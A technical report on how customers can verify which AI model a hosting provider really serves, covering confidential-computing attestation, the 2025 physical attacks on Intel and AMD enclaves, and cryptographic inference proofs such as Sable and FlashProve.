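The weights first pass through the virtual machine's memory, which the processor protects. The provider could tap the connection from there to the GPU, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights before sending them and adds a code that reveals any tampering. Sources disagree on whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Gu and colleagues, who studied an H100 system in detail, explain that code and data have to be in plaintext there for the GPU to use them. On their account, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and a hardware firewall keeps the host out. So the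 protection there depends on how well NVIDIA's design isolates that region. Gu and colleagues found the design hard to assess because most of it is closed and poorly documented.

Software inside the enclave can still write to GPU memory at any time. The launch measurement identifies this software, so a customer can inspect what it is able to do. The measured code and settings also show whether vLLM quantises the weights while loading them. The same inspection has to rule out other sources of weights, because a server that can download a different model on command, or replace its weights while running, would pass the disk check and could still answer with M'.

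Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage groups of servers, can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. They worry mainly about stolen secrets, but somebody with this access could also restart the server with other weights without changing the launch measurement. An image that supports a claim about the model therefore has to leave out remote logins, or at least restrict what they can do.

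When these conditions are met, verified loading nearly secures the loading link, from the committed file to the weights in memory. It also largely secures the computation link, because the measured software determines which weights the GPU uses. Both links still depend on trust in the hardware manufacturers and in the people who reviewed the software.

### Closed weights

A company with a secret model can run Modelwrap on its own files and publish only the root. Customers can't recompute the root, but they can check that it stays the same. If the company replaces or quantises the model on disk, both the root and the launch measurement change. Cai and colleagues suggest treating a secret model's public name as an alias for one particular hash.

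This assures customers that they get the same model every time, but it doesn't show which model it is. If the company had used M' from the first day and published the root of M', every check would succeed. Consistency is still useful to an evaluator, because if the root is the same today as it was on the day of the test, the weights are the ones that were tested, whatever the company calls them.

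An audit can show how the model behind a hash performs without publishing its weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that an auditor's software run benchmarks on the secret weights inside an enclave with a confidential GPU. The vendor would then present a certificate linking the scores to the hash. A customer who later sees this hash in a server's attestation report knows that the server loaded the weights that earned those scores. The vendor can also hide the weights from the hosting firm. In Tinfoil's version, the vendor encrypts the disk and releases the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation.

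### The running cost

Estimates of how much confidential mode slows a server range from under 1% to more than 60%. Cai and colleagues made an early measurement in 2025 with Llama-3-8B on one H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.88%. With a single request, it fell from 117 to 99, or 15.38%. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and by 16% with 64.

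The gap between the two throughput figures can be explained by converting them into time per step. If each step produces one token for every request, confidential mode lengthened the step from about 8.5 to 10.1 milliseconds for one request, and from about 65.9 to 67.9 milliseconds for 64. The added time is between 1.6 and 2 milliseconds in both cases, which is a smaller share of the total when the server is busy because the steps are longer.

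Asad and Grunseid measured a fixed delay of this kind on B200 GPUs, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. They used one machine and switched only the confidential features on and off. With the features on, each command the processor sends the GPU passes through an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. An ordinary vLLM server sent about 185 such commands per step, so the roughly 12 extra microseconds for each added more than 2 milliseconds per step. With eight requests at a time, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of about a third.

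Most of this loss is avoidable. The server can record a long series of commands and send them as one, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test. Confidential mode also makes the server wait while it copies each new token back from the GPU. On SGLang, another popular serving program, this wait reduced throughput by 34–39% for an 8-billion-parameter model. After the researchers moved the copying into the background and applied related patches, the loss was under 1% in most tests of a larger, 72-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

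Large models run on several GPUs, so the system also has to encrypt the traffic between them. With a 229-billion-parameter model and answers of about 2,000 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. With 256-token answers on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4%, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and this processing takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

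Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in the low figures. They also report the unfavourable results, which roughly agree with other work. Schambach and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 with standard serving software and reported an overhead of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64.

The 2.88% figure from 2025 may be too low for a well-used server, because the test system was slow, producing only 971 tokens per second for 64 requests. Asad and Grunseid got over 11,000 tokens per second from a model of the same size on their newer GPU without confidential mode, and an extra 2 milliseconds matters much more at that speed. A provider with patched software can expect to lose a few percent on long answers, while one that only switches on confidential mode could lose a third or more.

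Startup also takes longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted connection carried 3.5 gigabytes per second to the GPU instead of 51.6. At that speed, 140 gigabytes of weights take 40 seconds to arrive instead of less than 3, though the server has to send them only once. They did not time attestation. In inference tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, producing the attestation evidence from the processor and the GPU took between 0.7 and 1 second, which is negligible when a server starts but noticeable if a customer wants a new report with every short answer.

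## From an attested machine to a particular answer

A valid attestation report shows that some enclave started with the right software and, if the design covers the weights, loaded M. But the provider may also have many ordinary servers, so the customer still needs evidence that a particular answer came from the enclave and not from one of them.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, defines the roles in such a check in RFC 9334. As Schambach and colleagues outline them, the attester is the machine that supplies evidence about itself, the verifier examines that evidence, and the relying party decides whether to trust the machine. The verifier needs endorsements (such as the manufacturer's certificates), reference values (the measurements it expects) and a policy on what to accept. With a hosted model, the enclave is the attester and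 the customer is the relying party. The customer can run the verifier or use an outside service such as Intel's. If the provider runs the verifier and passes on only the verdict, the customer has to trust the provider to report it truthfully.

### Evidence for a connection

The usual way to link an answer to an enclave is to make sure that the customer's encrypted connection ends inside it:

1. The customer's software sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
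2. Software in the enclave generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It asks the hardware for a report and puts a hash of the public key and the nonce into REPORTDATA, the field for the enclave's own data.
3. The customer's software checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares the launch measurement with the published value.
4. It opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key can complete, and sends the prompt through it.

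The nonce rules out an old report, the measurement rules out the wrong software, and the key rules out every other machine. The encryption also protects the reply from changes in transit, so whatever the customer receives must have come from software inside the enclave.

If the report left out the key, the provider could keep one honest enclave to produce reports and answer customers from an ordinary server running M'. When a customer sent a nonce, the server would pass it to the enclave and return the enclave's report. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes this as a relay attack, in which the signatures and measurements are valid but belong to a different machine from the one answering the customer. With the key in the report, the relay fails because the server running M' doesn't have the matching private key.

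An ordinary website certificate shows which company runs a service, but not which of the company's machines the customer is connected to. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid certificate and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. The paper is mainly concerned with privacy. In the attack it studies, an intruder reads the customer's prompt, forwards it to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer. This attack would not change which model answered, since the answer would still come from M. A provider who wanted to pass off another model as M would answer the prompt with that model instead of forwarding it.

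The enclave's software also has to generate the key itself and offer no way to export it. Some designs put the service's long-term key into the report, and Gu, Chen and colleagues show that anyone with a copy of such a key can set up a receiver on ordinary equipment and still present the enclave's report. They treat this as theft by an outsider, but a provider who creates the key and then installs it in the enclave also has a copy.

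The paper's own system, TLSLatch, instead attests the temporary key that the server creates for each connection, and holds back the customer's data until the check succeeds. It works with existing applications and certificates. For small requests, it took 57–66% less time than an established design that runs one encrypted connection inside another.

Many large services have a gateway that decrypts incoming traffic before passing it on. If the customer's connection ends there, the gateway can replace the enclave's answer. A second layer of encryption that passes through the gateway and ends in the enclave prevents this. Alibaba Cloud's confidential model service uses this approach.

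### A receipt for an answer

All of this convinces only the customer who was on the connection. Both ends of an encrypted connection share the same session keys, so the customer could have made up either side of a saved transcript. A regulator who later read the transcript and the report would learn that an enclave held a certain key, but not what the enclave answered.

For that, the signed evidence has to cover the answer itself, as it does in PAL\*M. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He describe a signed record that they call a proof of inference (it is a hardware-backed signature, not a cryptographic proof of the computation):

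$$\sigma_{\text{inf}} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\pi, \sigma_{\text{in}}, \sigma_M, y),\ \text{nonce}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the system prompt and $y$ is the output. $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ is a signed record covering a hash of the input, and $\sigma_M$ is a signed record covering the hash of the weights that the enclave computed at startup. Changing the model, the input or a word of the answer invalidates the receipt.

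Anyone with the receipt, the prompt and the answer can recompute the hashes and follow the signatures up to the manufacturers' certificates. Duddu and He mention a regulator as a possible verifier. If the system prompt is secret, its owner can publish a commitment to it, which the verifier compares with the receipt. A third party can check a receipt long after it was issued, provided somebody has kept the certificates and the expected measurements.

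Customers can also use receipts to detect parallel serving, in which the provider runs M in the enclave only to produce evidence and sends the customer text from M'. The receipt contains the hash of M's text, which doesn't match the hash of the text the customer received. The customer's software has to compare the hashes for every answer and treat a missing receipt as a failure.

Getting a hardware signature for each answer takes time, so the enclave can instead generate a signing key, have the hardware attest it once, and sign the receipts with that key. In one of the experiments, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and up to six parties, hardware signatures took roughly 6 to 11 milliseconds per party, while signatures with the enclave's own key took about half a millisecond. PAL\*M takes far longer than either, probably because its time includes getting new evidence from the GPU. A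 provider can also put many answers into one Merkle tree and get a single signature on the root, without showing customers one another's answers.

Like real services, the design can pass an output through more than one model. A second model checks each output for private information, and a paraphrasing model rewrites any output that fails. In the tests, Qwen3-8B, which comes from a different company than the three models it supervised, did both jobs, so a customer may receive text that Qwen3-8B wrote from the main model's draft. Duddu and He therefore issue separate receipts for the check and the rewrite, each linked to the receipt for the original output. With only the first receipt, a customer who received a rewrite would have a valid signature on a draft that nobody outside the enclave saw, and none on the text they received.

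The receipt has no field for the temperature or other sampling settings, so a verifier who cares about those has to find them in the measured software. The receipt's central claim, that $y$ came from the model with hash $\sigma_M$, also depends on that software. A script in the enclave hashes the inputs and outputs after the computation and requests the signature. The hardware attests to the script but doesn't observe the forward pass, so the verifier has to check in the script's code that the output it hashes came from that model.

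### Genuine reports and the wrong model

A provider can exploit this dependence on software without forging anything. Suppose the program in the enclave accepts the customer's connection, sends the prompt to another server and returns the response. Every check succeeds, because the enclave holds the key, the connection ends inside it and the measurement matches the one the provider published for this program. But the answer comes from M', running on a machine that nobody has attested. The provider could also cheat with a program that fetches other weights after startup.

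The same trick works with an old release. Suppose a provider's January software let an administrator load other weights, and the March version removed this feature. The January image still has a valid signature and a measurement that was once on the official list. If the customer's software accepts any measurement that was ever on that list, the provider can run the January image again at any time. Gu, Chen and colleagues list a security version among the things that attestation evidence can contain, and a verifier can use it to reject releases below a minimum version. Otherwise, someone has to keep the verifier's list of accepted measurements current by removing old ones.

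Relying on evidence from two devices creates another weakness. A customer who requests the processor and GPU reports separately may get two genuine reports from different computers. The confidential processor could then be connected to an unprotected GPU, where the machine's owner can change the weights. In Schambach and colleagues' system, a module in the virtual machine's measured kernel requests the GPU's report. A separate attestation service examines that report together with the virtual machine's before issuing a signing key. This works as long as the processor's report is genuine, since that report is the reason to trust the kernel module.

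Someone therefore has to read the measured code, not just match its hash. They also need a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Without one, outsiders have to trust the company that compiled the program.

Cloud companies often don't give outsiders enough information to verify the software that runs beneath a customer's system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on confidential computing, reviews the large providers. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines as a signed binary without the source, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Microsoft has published the source of the layer that runs beneath a customer's system on Azure, but gives no way to confirm that the running copy was built from it. The engineer also describes configuration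 tables that the host passes to a virtual machine at startup. These can contain code that the machine's kernel runs with access to private memory, and Google publishes no signed reference values for them. Even if a model provider that rents such a machine publishes all of its own software, it can still depend on firmware that its customers cannot inspect.

### The physical attacks of 2025

The reports discussed so far have been genuine. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can obtain the means to forge such reports.

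In September, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs. They extracted a machine's secret key for signing attestation reports while the machine was "in fully trusted status", as The Hacker News (2025) quotes them. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed Battering RAM at about the same time. KU Leuven says the attack extracts protected data from both Intel and AMD servers with a part that costs under 50 euros.

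The Georgia Tech and Purdue group followed in October with TEE.fail, which affects TDX, the technology behind Intel's confidential virtual machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a summary of their attack, that it also cost under $1,000. On a fully updated machine, they extracted a key that Intel certifies for an individual processor, which let them sign any report without an enclave. According to the Ritual engineer, one forged report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite having nonsensical measurements.

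The demonstration most relevant to model identity involved dstack, software for running programs in confidential virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it were their own. They ran a front end for a language model without hardware protection, and it passed NVIDIA's attestation. Tying the GPU report to the processor's report through the kernel doesn't prevent this, because the attacker forges the processor's report.

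According to the same summary, on AMD's newest server processors the researchers extracted only signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. But the lower-overhead version of Duddu and He's design signs its receipts with a key kept inside the virtual machine. An owner who extracted that key could issue receipts for any text, and the hardware's attestation of the key would still be genuine. Duddu and He tested on Intel hardware, and their analysis excludes attacks that spy on the enclave from outside.

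An extracted key also casts doubt on old receipts, because whoever has the key today can produce a receipt that appears to be a year old. A third party who wants to rely on receipts from before the theft needs an independent record of when they were made, such as a public log.

### What the chipmakers replied

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope for their products. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access, and that it would not register the findings as a vulnerability. Intel offers a mode on recent processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but doesn't present it as a defense against WireTap. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)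 gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

A later update is unlikely to help. Intel has indicated that it can't change the relevant part of current processors through software, and Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for robust hardware fixes is "not realistic as of 2026".

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud use. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers, other tenants and the occasional dishonest employee. An intruder would have to get past guards, cameras and locked cages to reach the right server, and the cloud company wants those protections to work. The Ritual engineer argues that such an attack inside a big data centre would involve several people, any of whom might talk.

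When a provider has to prove which model it runs, the party under suspicion may own the machine. It then doesn't need to break in, its own staff control the cameras, and it can take a server to a workshop for a month. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace. The provider pays for the forging equipment once and saves money on every answer it serves from a smaller model. With one extracted key, it can sign reports for a whole fleet. An auditor who collected reports from many customers might notice that one processor appeared to be serving all of them, but an individual customer would not.

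Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, goes further in a passage that the Ritual engineer quotes. She calls it a bad idea to use the technology "to remove your host from the trust boundary". In her view, its purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customer data. Proving a model's identity against the wishes of the machine's owner would require removing the host from the trust boundary, which she thinks the technology can't do.

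### Custody of the hardware

The remaining option is to establish who has physical control of the machine. Phala (2025), the company behind dstack, conceded after TEE.fail that attestation alone doesn't prove where a program runs. On Google's cloud, the Ritual engineer found no signature that ties a confidential virtual machine's report to Google's buildings. Someone could download the published firmware, run it on the right processor in a basement, and get a report that looks the same.

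Sakurai proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate containing the unique identifier of the machine's processor. After checking the attestation report, the verifier compares the processor's identifier with the one in the certificate. This adds about 5 milliseconds. It also stops a forger who has extracted a key from another machine, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the other machine's processor, which the organisation has not certified.

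AMD can similarly certify report-signing keys for particular cloud companies, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its own processors. The Ritual engineer wrote that the tools for Intel's scheme had not shipped, but Sakurai, writing later, describes them as part of Intel's attestation software. Proof of Cloud instead sends people to confirm that a processor is in a particular company's data centre, which is hard to do for thousands of machines.

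Each of these schemes requires trust in whoever guards the hardware instead of trust that the hardware can resist its owner. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If a model provider runs its own data centre, the certificate would only confirm that the provider under suspicion has the machine. Custody helps when the provider rents servers from a company that has no stake in which model runs on them and keeps the provider's staff away from the hardware. To forge a report, the provider would then need that company's help or a bribed technician. This is a much better safeguard than the provider's own promise, but customers who rely on it must trust the hosting company as well as the chipmaker.

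## Cryptographic proofs that a forward pass was computed

With an inference proof, a customer doesn't have to trust the chipmaker or the hosting company. The provider can compute the answer on any machine, including its own, and sends the proof with the answer. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software, and owning the hardware doesn't help the provider forge it.

The verifier starts with four things: the architecture, written as a function $f$ of the weights and an input, the input $x$, the output $y$, and a commitment $c$ to the weights. The prover's claim is

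$$\exists\, W:\quad \mathrm{Com}(W) = c \quad\text{and}\quad f(W, x) = y$$

The claim is that some weights $W$ match the commitment $c$ and make the architecture $f$ return $y$ on $x$. Proving it secures both the loading and computation links, because it no longer matters which weights were in which memory. The proof also secures the answer link if $f$ includes the sampling rule and $y$ is the text the customer received. Parallel serving then fails, since the provider would have to prove that M returns text that M' generated. The proof does not cover the name link, from the public name to $c$.

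Proving only that some weights match the hash and produce the output is too weak. A hash is much shorter than a weights file, so countless files share each hash, even though nobody can find two that do. Proof systems therefore aim to show that the prover actually has such weights.

A cryptographic proof system needs at least two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim almost never can. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that its system, also called Sable, accepts a false claim at $2^{-103}$ per attempt. A cheat who made $2^{60}$ attempts, about a billion billion, would have about a one in nine trillion chance of success.

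The third property, zero-knowledge, means that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. A company that keeps its weights secret needs this property. Sable lacks it, and each of its proofs reveals a random sample of an encoded copy of the weights. Solberg calculates that a client who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out every weight by linear algebra, and therefore limits the system to open-weight models.

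### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and there is a quick way to check a matrix product. Suppose the prover has multiplied $A$ by $B$ and reports the result $C$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

To check $C$ without redoing the multiplication, the verifier picks a random vector, say $r = (1, 2)$. It computes $Br = (17, 23)$ and then $A(Br) = (63, 143)$. It also computes $Cr = (63, 143)$. The two results must agree if $C = AB$. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, $Cr$ would be $(63, 145)$, and the verifier would reject.

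Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the textbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the check takes $3n^2$. For matrices of size 5,120, the width of the open model Qwen2.5-32B, the textbook method takes 134 billion multiplications and the check takes 79 million, about 1,700 times fewer.

A wrong $C$ can still pass for some choices of $r$. To bound the chance of this, proof systems do all their arithmetic on remainders after division by a prime $p$, which form a field of $p$ elements. If $C$ is wrong, some row of $C - AB$ contains a nonzero entry. Once every other entry of $r$ is fixed, exactly one of the $p$ possible values for the entry that multiplies it makes the row's product with $r$ zero and hides the error. So a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Sable's prime is a little over two billion, and Solberg draws the random numbers from a much larger field to reduce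 the risk further.

All this assumes the prover can't predict $r$. A prover who knew that $r$ would be $(1, 2)$ could replace the row $(43, 50)$ with $(45, 49)$, because $45 + 2 \times 49$ is also 143. So the verifier has to choose $r$ after receiving $C$. To avoid a live exchange for every answer, most systems compute the random numbers by hashing everything the prover has sent so far, so any change to $C$ also changes $r$. This technique is called the Fiat–Shamir transform.

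### The sumcheck protocol

This check by itself is useless to an API customer, who has none of the three matrices. $B$ holds the provider's weights, and $A$ and $C$ hold activations. With the sumcheck protocol, the verifier needs only a single number from each matrix.

Take the bottom right entry of $C$, which is $3 \times 6 + 4 \times 8 = 50$. Draw a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line $a(t) = 3 + t$ gives 3 at $t = 0$ and 4 at $t = 1$, and the line $b(t) = 6 + 2t$ gives 6 and 8. The exchange then goes as follows:

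1. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, $g(t) = 18 + 12t + 2t^2$.
2. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50$.
3. The verifier picks a random $t$, say 5, and computes $g(5) = 128$.
4. The verifier obtains $a(5) = 8$ and $b(5) = 16$, and checks that $8 \times 16 = 128$.

Suppose the prover claims the entry is 51. The true $g$ would fail the second step, so the prover has to send a different quadratic, such as $18 + 13t + 2t^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. At $t = 5$ this gives 133, which is not $8 \times 16 = 128$. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of $t$, so a false claim passes the check with probability at most $2/p$.

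Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 products takes only 13 rounds. The prover still has to process every term, but the verifier handles only 13 short polynomials and, at the end, one value from each list. The same method works for a whole matrix product once the verifier has combined its rows and columns at random, much as with $r$ above.

The verifier still needs $a(5)$ and $b(5)$. The previous layer produced the activations in $a$, so "$a(5) = 8$" becomes a claim about that layer, and the prover and verifier run sumcheck again to check it. They repeat this for each earlier layer until the claim is about the input, which the verifier has. This procedure is called GKR, after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

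The value $b(5)$ depends on the weights, so the prover establishes it by opening the commitment. This opening shows that all the committed weights in a table, combined in one particular way, give 16, whereas the Merkle openings described earlier reveal one piece of a file. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme in which an opening for a table of nearly 17 million weights takes only 1,184 bytes.

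This step catches a substitute model. Suppose M' has a 7 where M has the 8. Its result is $3 \times 6 + 4 \times 7 = 46$, and the prover can send a consistent polynomial, $(3 + t)(6 + t)$, which equals 88 at $t = 5$. But the opening of M's commitment gives $b(5) = 16$, and $8 \times 16$ is 128, not 88. The verifier therefore rejects the second forgery, a consistent record of the wrong model, without seeing any weights.

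### Rounding and lookup tables

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, and they use functions such as the exponential in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

The usual answer to the first problem is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every number as a whole multiple of some small unit. Sable uses units of 1/1,024 for the activations it passes from layer to layer, so 1.5 becomes 1,536. Products have too many digits and need rounding, and the proof has to cover each rounding.

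With remainders, an equation can hold in the field but be false for ordinary numbers. For example, 60 + 60 equals 19 modulo 101. A dishonest prover could exploit this to change the result, so Solberg adds limits that keep every quantity in Sable's equations small enough to prevent it. The older systems zkLLM and zkGPT use primes so large that nothing wraps around, which is simpler but makes each operation slower.

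For the exponential and other awkward functions, the prover uses a lookup table that lists every permitted input with its output. The proof then has to show that each pair the computation used is in the table. A common method, LogUp, turns this into a sum of fractions. If the prover looked up the entries 2, 2 and 5, the verifier picks a random $Z$ and checks that

$$\frac{1}{Z-2}+\frac{1}{Z-2}+\frac{1}{Z-5}=\frac{2}{Z-2}+\frac{1}{Z-5}$$

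The left side has a term for each lookup, and the right side has a term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the prover claims to have used it. If the prover had used a 7 that isn't in the table, the left side would contain $1/(Z-7)$, and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of $Z$. Sumcheck then verifies the two long sums.

A prover could also cheat by using the forged 7 exactly $p$ times, which would add $p/(Z-7)$ to the left side, and that is zero modulo $p$. This can't happen in practice with huge primes. But Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times its prime, so Solberg divides them into chunks of at most about a billion.

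The tables are part of the model, since altering the exponential table could change the answers without changing any weights. Solberg therefore requires the verifier to get a digest of the tables from a public registry, never from the server. With open weights, anyone can recompute that digest.

### From the scores to the customer's text

Proof systems differ in how many of the steps between the model's scores and the final text they cover. Sable covers all of them. The customer's software sends a nonce, and both sides hash it with the commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings to get the seed, so the provider can't choose the seed. The proof covers the draw of each token and the rule for stopping. If it didn't cover the stopping rule, a provider could save money by cutting replies short, and the shortened replies would still pass verification.

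The prover runs the finished text through the model in one pass, rather than repeating the generation token by token, and proves that the scores at each position lead to the next token. The verifier checks the proof against the complete sequence of tokens. If the provider puts a hidden system prompt in front of the request, its proof covers a different sequence, and the verifier rejects it.

Solberg points out that at temperatures above zero, a server could still refuse requests until a nonce yields a favorable seed. The customer's only defenses are to count refusals or to withhold the nonce until the server has committed to answering.

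### The cost of a proof

zkLLM, from 2024, was the first well-known system to handle language models of practical size. It hides the weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cite its time of about 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters, and put the general overhead of such proofs at a factor of 1,000 or more. The cause, as they explain it, is that the prover performs expensive cryptographic operations for every elementary step of the computation. They judged that full proofs of large models still appeared infeasible, and proposed spot checks along random paths through the network instead.

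Two systems from November 2026 have weakened that judgement. Sable is by Tomer Solberg of the company MoonMath.ai. FlashProve is an open-source prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The table gives one typical result for each of these systems and for NanoZK, which takes a different approach. The FlashProve and zkLLM times are the ones Solberg cites for comparison.

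| System | Computation | Hardware | Proving time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | one A100 GPU | 803 s | approximates functions without fixing the served model's exact rounding |
| NanoZK | a single layer of width 128 | one CPU | 94 s | no complete model at GPT-2's size |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | one H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | 223 s | by default checks one generated token per request |
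| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | doesn't hide the weights |

These times are not directly comparable, so Solberg divides each one by the number of parameters and tokens. This gives 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM, 0.69 for Sable and 0.56 for FlashProve, an improvement by a factor of 40 or more in two years. The FlashProve figure counts only about 16 billion of Maverick's 400 billion parameters, because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through a small part of the network. Newer hardware explains some of the improvement, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100. Sable also does less work than the other two because it doesn't hide the weights.

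### Proofs layer by layer

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of the network separately. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output activations. The verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment, so the prover can't swap in different activations between proofs. No single proof has to cover the whole network, and separate machines can work on different layers at the same time. The proofs are also small, totaling about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model. However, NanoZK is the hardest system to compare with the others because its models are small.

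Wang ran the tests on one Intel processor with 64 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. A complete layer of width 256 needed more memory than that. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters and a width of 768. Wang projects that it would take about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence, and about two minutes with a GPU for each layer. On the CPU, running the layers in parallel made the measured work only 2.66 times faster because the processes competed for the same cache.

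Wang reports that the layer's MLP takes about 6.3 seconds to prove at every width from 64 to 768. In GPT-2's design, the number of MLP weights grows from about 33,000 to 4.7 million over this range, while the proof keeps the same 131,000 rows. It is hard to see how a proof of fixed size could check all of the larger model's multiplications without some further shortcut, so the flat time may not carry over to a full proof.

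Wang ranks layers by how strongly errors in them affect the output, so that auditors who can't check every layer can choose which to check. In three models, the top half of the layers accounted for 62% to 86% of the total sensitivity. Checking only those layers saves work but doesn't guarantee that the whole forward pass was computed correctly, because a provider who guesses which layers the auditor will skip can change them. Wang acknowledges that full soundness requires checking every layer.

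### Proving only the polynomial part

Liang and colleagues make proving more efficient by changing the model. Their system, GKR-HND, uses networks with a large "backbone" of additions and multiplications and a small set of correction values that handle the parts requiring square roots or division. Simpler formulas replace softmax attention and the activation functions. The prover can then use GKR for the backbone without lookup tables. The corrections add very little data, at 26 numbers per token in each layer for a model with 12 attention heads.

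The proof shows that the backbone produces a certain output from a certain input, assuming the corrections are right. Someone who can choose the corrections can therefore change the output and still have a valid proof. In the intended design, the verifier's side would compute the corrections or have an independent party do it. In the experiment with pretrained models, Liang and colleagues took them from the original networks and fixed them in advance. The proof also doesn't cover tokenization or the first step, which turns tokens into vectors. Liang and colleagues write that neither of their experiments amounts to end-to-end verified inference.

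Checking the proof also takes a lot of computation, so the verifier hands part of it to an outside worker, who evaluates large public tables at points the verifier chooses and signs the results. The protocol assumes that this worker and the provider don't collude, which brings back a trusted party. It also relies on a registrar to enter the right model, and on someone to erase the secret numbers behind the commitments at the end of setup. The protocol therefore falls well short of the claim at the start of this section for a customer who wants to trust nobody.

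### What FlashProve and Sable cover

The case for using FlashProve is strongest for closed models, because it hides the weights. The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the model and must repeat this step after roughly 16 million requests. Help Net Security reports that the proof for each 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. According to Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, though a customer would wait longer because it works on 24 requests at once.

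Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, points out that each proof in the main benchmark checked a single generated token. If M' picks the same next token as M 80% of the time, it will pass four such checks in five, so a pass is weak evidence that the provider ran M rather than a good substitute. FlashProve has another mode that checks every token of a reply with no measurable loss of speed, but its test is looser and can pass tokens other than M's top choice. Neither mode covers random sampling, and according to Solberg, a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes to generate could leak information about the weights, a risk that the prototype doesn't address.

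Soundness also depends on the program that checks the proof. Anthropic's team wrote formal proofs of FlashProve's security in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument. They built a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof, but the formal guarantee covers only the Lean verifier. The team doesn't promise that the published paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code that runs match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

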